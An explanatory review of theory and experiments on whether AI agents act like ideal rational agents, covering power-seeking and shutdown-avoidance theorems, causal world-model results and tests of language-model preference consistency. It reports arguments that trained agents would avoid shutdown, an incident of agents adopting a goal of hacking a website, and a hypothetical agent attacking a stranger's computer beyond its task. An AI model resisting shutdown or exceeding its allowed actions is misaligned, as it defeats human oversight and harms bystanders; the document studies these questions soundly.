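In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Krámar tried to extend the theory to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when the choice comes up in a new situation. Experiments have shown that more than one goal can fit an agent's training. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but the goal of collecting keys also fit its training. When they put the agent somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

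Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that broader training leaves less room for these mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an AI system would do when acting on its own. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another agent's goal of hacking a website. Thorstad's comparison with his own values also assumes that his upbringing covered situations like meeting an old lady at a crossing, whereas Krakovna and Krámar's result is about situations that training didn't cover. Who is right about a particular system depends on how far its training shapes its goals in new situations, which can't be determined by counting reward functions.

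### Splitting the shutdown state

Thorstad's most damaging objection is about what counts as one outcome. Suppose engineers replace the robot's shutdown state with ten connected states in which it harmlessly counts sheep and can never return to work. There are now 13 final outcomes, and if their values are random, the best one is a sheep-counting state ten times in 13. The same reasoning that made staying on likely now implies that the robot will probably stop working and count sheep.

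If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because a sensible robot would see the ten states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the robot would do. A defender could say that real goals concern the outside world, so a robot with such goals would distinguish many ways of running a warehouse but treat all sheep-counting alike. That seems plausible, but it assumes something about what AI systems will want, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

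Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Under their definition of power, an agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales also counts as seeking power.

### Where power predicts and where it doesn't

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. He argues that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then it is obviously useful and the claim is uninteresting. Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but says that disempowering humans might close some options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

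Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He represents an agent's position as the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is random, with no outcome more likely than any other to get a high value. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the additional lotteries let the agent do a little better whatever it wants, it is practically certain to choose the first position.

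Survival is an example of a more powerful position, since a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Tarsney answers the objection that his results are trivial by pointing out that they also bear on what an agent will give up or risk. An agent that is certain to prefer the more powerful position will take at least a small risk to reach it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all. Suppose the warehouse robot can either rule out one of the four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If it values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, ruling out the fourth gives it an expected value of 1, and raising the chance of one of the others gives it 5/6. If it values only one outcome,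 ruling out another gives it 1/3, and raising the chance of the one it wants gives it 1/2. So ranking the two choices by power can't predict which one the robot will make unless we know something about what kinds of goals robots have.

The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The risk an agent would take to get it depends on its current prospects. Suppose the robot's best outcome has utility 1 and its worst, which would follow a failed attempt, has utility 0. The robot will accept up to an 80% chance of failure if its current prospects have an expected utility of 0.2, but only up to 10% if they have an expected utility of 0.9.

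Tarsney concludes that the argument from power is most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for understanding systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power and trying to gain power is risky. He adds that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if several friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, they compete for power, at least to some extent.

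### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

The theorems about world models start from an agent's success and don't assume that its goals are random. They bear on a dispute in robotics about whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, since the world is its own best model. Levine's example of a device without an internal model is a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. A device that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to track what causes what.

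Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about an agent that faces a single decision and is told what has changed in its environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If its regret is at most δ after every change in a broad class, an observer who knows its utility function can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices alone. A causal model shows which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its causes. The possible error in the model is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

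The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a medical AI chooses between an antibiotic, which cures only bacterial infections, and an antiviral, which cures only viral ones. Each cure is worth 1. On a ward where every patient has had a vaccine, the chance that an infection is bacterial is r, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the AI that the next patient comes from this ward with probability q, and otherwise certainly has a bacterial infection. The AI chooses the antibiotic when q is low and the antiviral when q is high. At the switching point, the two treatments are equally good:

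qr + (1 − q) = q(1 − r), which gives r = 1 − 1/(2q)

If the AI switches at q = 62.5%, then r is 20%. The observer repeats this for a ward without the vaccine. If the AI now switches at about 83%, r is 40% there, so the vaccine affects which infections people get. Richens and Everitt show that with enough such comparisons, the observer can recover the whole causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility, including variables that the agent never observes.

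An imperfect AI might switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.05, it must switch between 59.4% and 65.6%, so the observer's estimate of r will be between about 16% and 24%. If its regret is at most 0.01, the estimate will be between 19.2% and 20.8%, so a fifth of the regret leaves about a fifth of the possible error.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose with low regret after such changes. The theorem has exceptions. For example, a variable that makes the agent's utility more uncertain without changing its average never affects the best choice, so the agent's choices can't reveal it. If the agent has some regret, its choices may also fail to reveal weak causes. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to diagnosing a patient but not to steering a robot.

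### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents whose actions change the world. The paper considers goals of up to n steps and assumes that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It doesn't assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility, which, according to the paper, current AI agents violate.

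The method again looks for a switching point. For example, a robot could get a choice of goals: press a left button and then have a sticking door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or press a right button and have it open more than 60 times. The button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely. By replacing 60 with other numbers, an observer can estimate how often the door opens. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most:

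√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the robot does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps. For a door that opens half the time, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1. If the robot meets the same standard on goals of up to 401 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.05. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal if it can pursue long goals.

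The bound is much less informative about rare events. At 101 steps, it allows an error of about 0.02 for something that happens 1% of the time, so the robot could behave as if this never happened, or as if it happened three times as often as it does. If an agent is optimal only for goals about the immediate result of its first action, its choices put no useful limit on these probabilities.

Neither theorem shows how the agent works internally. Levine points out that the agent's competent responses imply the recovered model, but the agent may not represent it in any recognisable form. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation would satisfy both theorems. Researchers have to look inside a system to find out how it works. In one study that Richens and Everitt discuss, a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello learned an internal representation of the board.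 When researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training.

### What each bridging claim needs

Someone applying the multi-step theorem to a warehouse system could claim that the system's behaviour implies the probability that a door will stick, to within 0.1 of the true value. Engineers could gather evidence for this by giving the system long goals and measuring how often it succeeds. The proof uses only n composite goals, not every goal of that length. The engineers would still have to estimate the best possible success rate and allow for a real warehouse being less predictable than the theorem's world, which has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules and is fully visible to the agent. But they would know what to measure and how much error to expect.

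No test of skill could support the matching claim about power, because even the robot that picks at random stays on three times out of four. An engineer would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and Levine says a theory that could predict this would be an important advance in AI safety.

The switching-point method can't fill that gap, because it requires the observer to know the agent's utility function. The medical AI that switches at 62.5% may estimate that 20% of infections are bacterial and value both cures equally, or it may estimate that 40% are bacterial and value curing a viral infection 1.67 times as much. It would switch at the same point in either case. Levine notes that without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't reveal both an agent's beliefs and its preferences.

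The multi-step theorem also assumes that every state can eventually lead to every other. This rules out permanent shutdown, the case Turner and colleagues care most about, because a robot that is shut down can always get back to work.

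## What tests of current AI systems show about their rationality

Current AI agents violate the axioms of expected utility. Researchers have tried to measure how badly, mostly by having language models make thousands of choices and checking whether the choices are consistent with each other. The results depend heavily on the subject and wording of the choices. Most of the models tested are older than the best ones now available.

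### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, put the options in both orders, and counted how often it chose each one. They then looked for utilities that would explain the counts. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering:

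P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84%, and A over C 98%. Choices in the first two pairs therefore predict choices in the third, so a good fit is evidence that the model's choices are consistent with one another.

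The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on a general-knowledge exam. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each choice. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

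This is the best evidence that language models approach the ideal agent as they improve. But the method averages over the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50% on every pair and look indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus model's nearly even choices on matters of taste could reflect either indifference or a fixed preference for one position. Translating 18 dilemmas into English also moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average.

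### Changing the order and strengthening the options

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the two presentation orders separate. They showed GPT-5.2 and four other models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm, made 21 pairs. Each model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, for a total of 12 sets. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

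In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so in about one set in 400, so the models were not choosing at random. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok's ranking almost reversed. A model that mostly picks the first option could behave like this. If the options always appeared in the same sequence, it would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the sequence would reverse that ranking. Passing a transitivity test in one order is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks the options at all.

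When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match any of the model's individual sets. Averaging is a sensible way to remove a bias unrelated to the outcomes, so the mismatch doesn't refute the fitted utilities. However, the average may be a poor guide to the single answer a user gets from one wording.

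A model that chooses inconsistently might have one ranking and make random errors in applying it, or it might switch between several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested both explanations on seven models and four tasks. The models judged which of two cities was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. If a model with one ranking and random errors chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often and by too much for random errors to explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

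A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. Such a mixture can produce cyclic choices, much as a board can vote in a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Chawla and colleagues estimate that it took nearly five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the runaway car. For Gemma 4 31B, it took only one there but about three for jokes.

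Wasson and colleagues' results are less favourable to this explanation, since a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Suppose a model puts x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time. If every answer came from some consistent ranking, the model would have to put x above z at least 80% of the time, because only 10% of the rankings could put y above x and only 10% could put z above y. If it does so only 60% of the time, no mixture fits exactly, even though the majority choices form a consistent ranking. A mixture can still approximate the answers better than a single ranking does.

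In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim that consistency grows with capability. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and prepared weaker and stronger versions of each, for a total of seven levels per outcome. For example, a model that chooses an endangered species' partial recovery over some other outcome should also choose the species' full recovery over that outcome. They had models choose between each level and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and counted a sequence of levels as consistent if the model never chose a better level less often than a worse one.

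When the models compared two levels directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But on average across 16 versions of the models, only 59.5% of the sequences were consistent. The table gives this percentage for six models with and without reasoning (working through the question before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
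| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.4 was less consistent than its smaller sibling, Mini, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5.

One small dip makes a sequence fail the test, but a model that chooses all seven levels equally often passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and unusually flat results, so part of its lead may come from ignoring differences between the levels. The study is good evidence that a larger model isn't automatically more consistent, but another measure might rank the models differently.

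### Budgets and investments

Models do better when the options come with numbers. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, a budget test much like the one Dutch adults took. The model made 25 choices about how to divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The goods were risky assets, money now or later, money for itself or someone else, and meat or tomatoes. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, its average score was at least 0.997 for each kind of good, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for a sample of 347 Americans.

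The researchers then changed how they stated the prices, for example from "1 point buys 5 units" to "1 unit costs 0.2 points". GPT-3.5's scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.90, even though the budgets were the same. Its scores also fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 when it had to pick from a list of 11 options. People's scores dropped too, but by less. The researchers suggest that when the question looked unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as phrases about splitting equally.

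Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a milder version of the same weakness in twelve newer models. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. They almost never chose an investment that was worse in both respects, and they ranked investments consistently. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one already there, could change the strength of a model's preference. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

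All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Suppose a model scores an investment by its return minus k times the square of its standard deviation, with both measured in percent. Given one investment that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, the model chooses the first if k is above about 0.023 and the second if it is lower. Two equally consistent models can therefore choose different investments. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target.

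*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. According to the summary in *Revealed Rationality*, violations were widespread but much less common when models reasoned for longer. In the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise money. Those two tests measure how well a model pursues a goal it is given, which is useful to know before giving it a budget, but they don't show that it has consistent preferences of its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results from budget tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

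### Consistent and random errors

When an AI system does something its users don't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same question at least 30 times and dividing the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety.

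The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. This was also true when comparing long and short attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, more random on the hardest.

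The random share of a model's error can rise even as its answers become less random. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. The random share rises from 25% to 50%, but the variance is halved and total error falls by three quarters. Averaging ten of the large model's attempts would cut its variance to 0.005 and the random share to about 9%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

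Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with a clear right answer that the model was trying to find. They acknowledge that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias could dominate as the model improves. The study is also about mistakes, and a model can make random mistakes in physics without having inconsistent preferences.

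### Stated preferences and actions

Most tests of preferences ask a model what it would choose, but it may act differently when it has a task to finish. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the values models report don't predict their later judgements. For example, an agent assigned to break into a practice computer might attack a stranger's computer instead, and keep trying new methods even after someone tells it that the owner is a real person with no part in the exercise. Yet the same agent would say that such an attack is harmful if someone asked it separately.

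The imaginary agent's persistence would suggest that it had a goal, but its stated view of the attack would be a poor predictor of its actions. Researchers who only asked the agent which outcomes it prefers would probably record a preference against such attacks.

The agent might attack because it cares about the harm but cares more about finishing the task, or because it doesn't believe the owner is real. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing and −c to harming a real owner, and believes with probability q that the owner is real. It attacks if q × c is less than 1. An agent with c = 2 and q = 40% attacks, and so does one with c = 0.8 that is certain the owner is real, because q × c is 0.8 for both. Convincing the first agent that the owner is real would stop it, but the second already believes this and attacks anyway.

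The same problem would affect comparisons between agents. If a newer agent attacked less often but also remarked more often that someone was testing it, it might care more about the harm, or it might only be better at noticing tests.

### What choices cannot reveal

An observer who knows an agent's goals exactly may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved this for agents that choose optimally given their own beliefs and correctly predict the effects of their actions in the setting where the observer watches them.

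One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of the patients it has seen, 40% have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of those patients and treatment A for half of them. Doctors then use the AI for people who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. B will work for between 40% and 100% of these people, because nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure changes. By the same reasoning, A will work for between 20% and 80%. The AI may believe that B is better by up to 80 percentage points or that A is better by up to 40, and we can't tell which from its past choices.

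If 90% of the earlier patients had had that level of blood pressure, B would work for at least 90% and A for at most 55%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose B. Tests therefore support predictions best when the new conditions were already common in the tests.

Even a complete record of an agent's choices would not settle what counts as its preferences. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles after noticing that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an ones. On one account, she has fixed preferences that she can only partly discern, and seeing the worse noodles helps her judge how good the Xi'an noodles are. On the other, her preferences are just her tendencies to favor one option or another in each situation.

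Aronowitz gives both accounts the same mathematics, so they predict the same choices, but they differ on how the diner is rational. On the first account, her preferences are consistent, but she sometimes fails to act on them. On the second, she always acts on her preferences, but they are inconsistent. Either description could also apply to the models that changed the strength of their preferences when Buchanan and Foster added a worse investment.

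Looking inside a model may not identify its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. But Aronowitz argues that decision theory places no conditions on an ideal agent's inner workings, so it can't determine which internal pattern counts as the agent's preferences. Engineers may not need an answer, because it is often enough to know whether altering a pattern changes what the system does, and experiments can test that.

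### Which idealisations current systems approach

Current AI models come closest to consistent preferences when the options have a few numerical features and the format stays the same. An economist could reasonably treat a model as an expected-utility maximiser when it chooses between investments, after checking that reordering the options makes little difference. The same assumption would be unsafe for moral trade-offs, where swapping the order of two options can change which one the model chooses.

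Language models' beliefs are further from the ideal. *Revealed Rationality* reviews studies that found systematic violations of the rules of probability, including in forecasts by models that reason at length. The models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Language models also often failed to update correctly on new evidence, but they did much better after being trained on the predictions of a model that updates correctly.

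All AI systems have limited computation, but agents can now carry out much longer tasks than before. Levine reports that the software tasks they complete about half the time have doubled in length roughly every seven months since 2019, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length reached about 16 hours in May 2026. This progress is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more random as tasks get longer, because total error can fall while its random share rises.

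AI systems are therefore getting closer to the ideal in competence, and probably in consistency on tasks where developers can recognise a better answer and train for it. The evidence conflicts for choices between values. Mazeika and colleagues found steady improvement with capability, but Ajayi and colleagues found no improvement with size among the GPT-5.4 models. Reasoning usually helps, and most of Wasson and colleagues' criticism concerns models that had to answer without it. Repeating their test with reasoning switched on, and with the two orders still separate, would show how much of the inconsistency comes from answering without reasoning.
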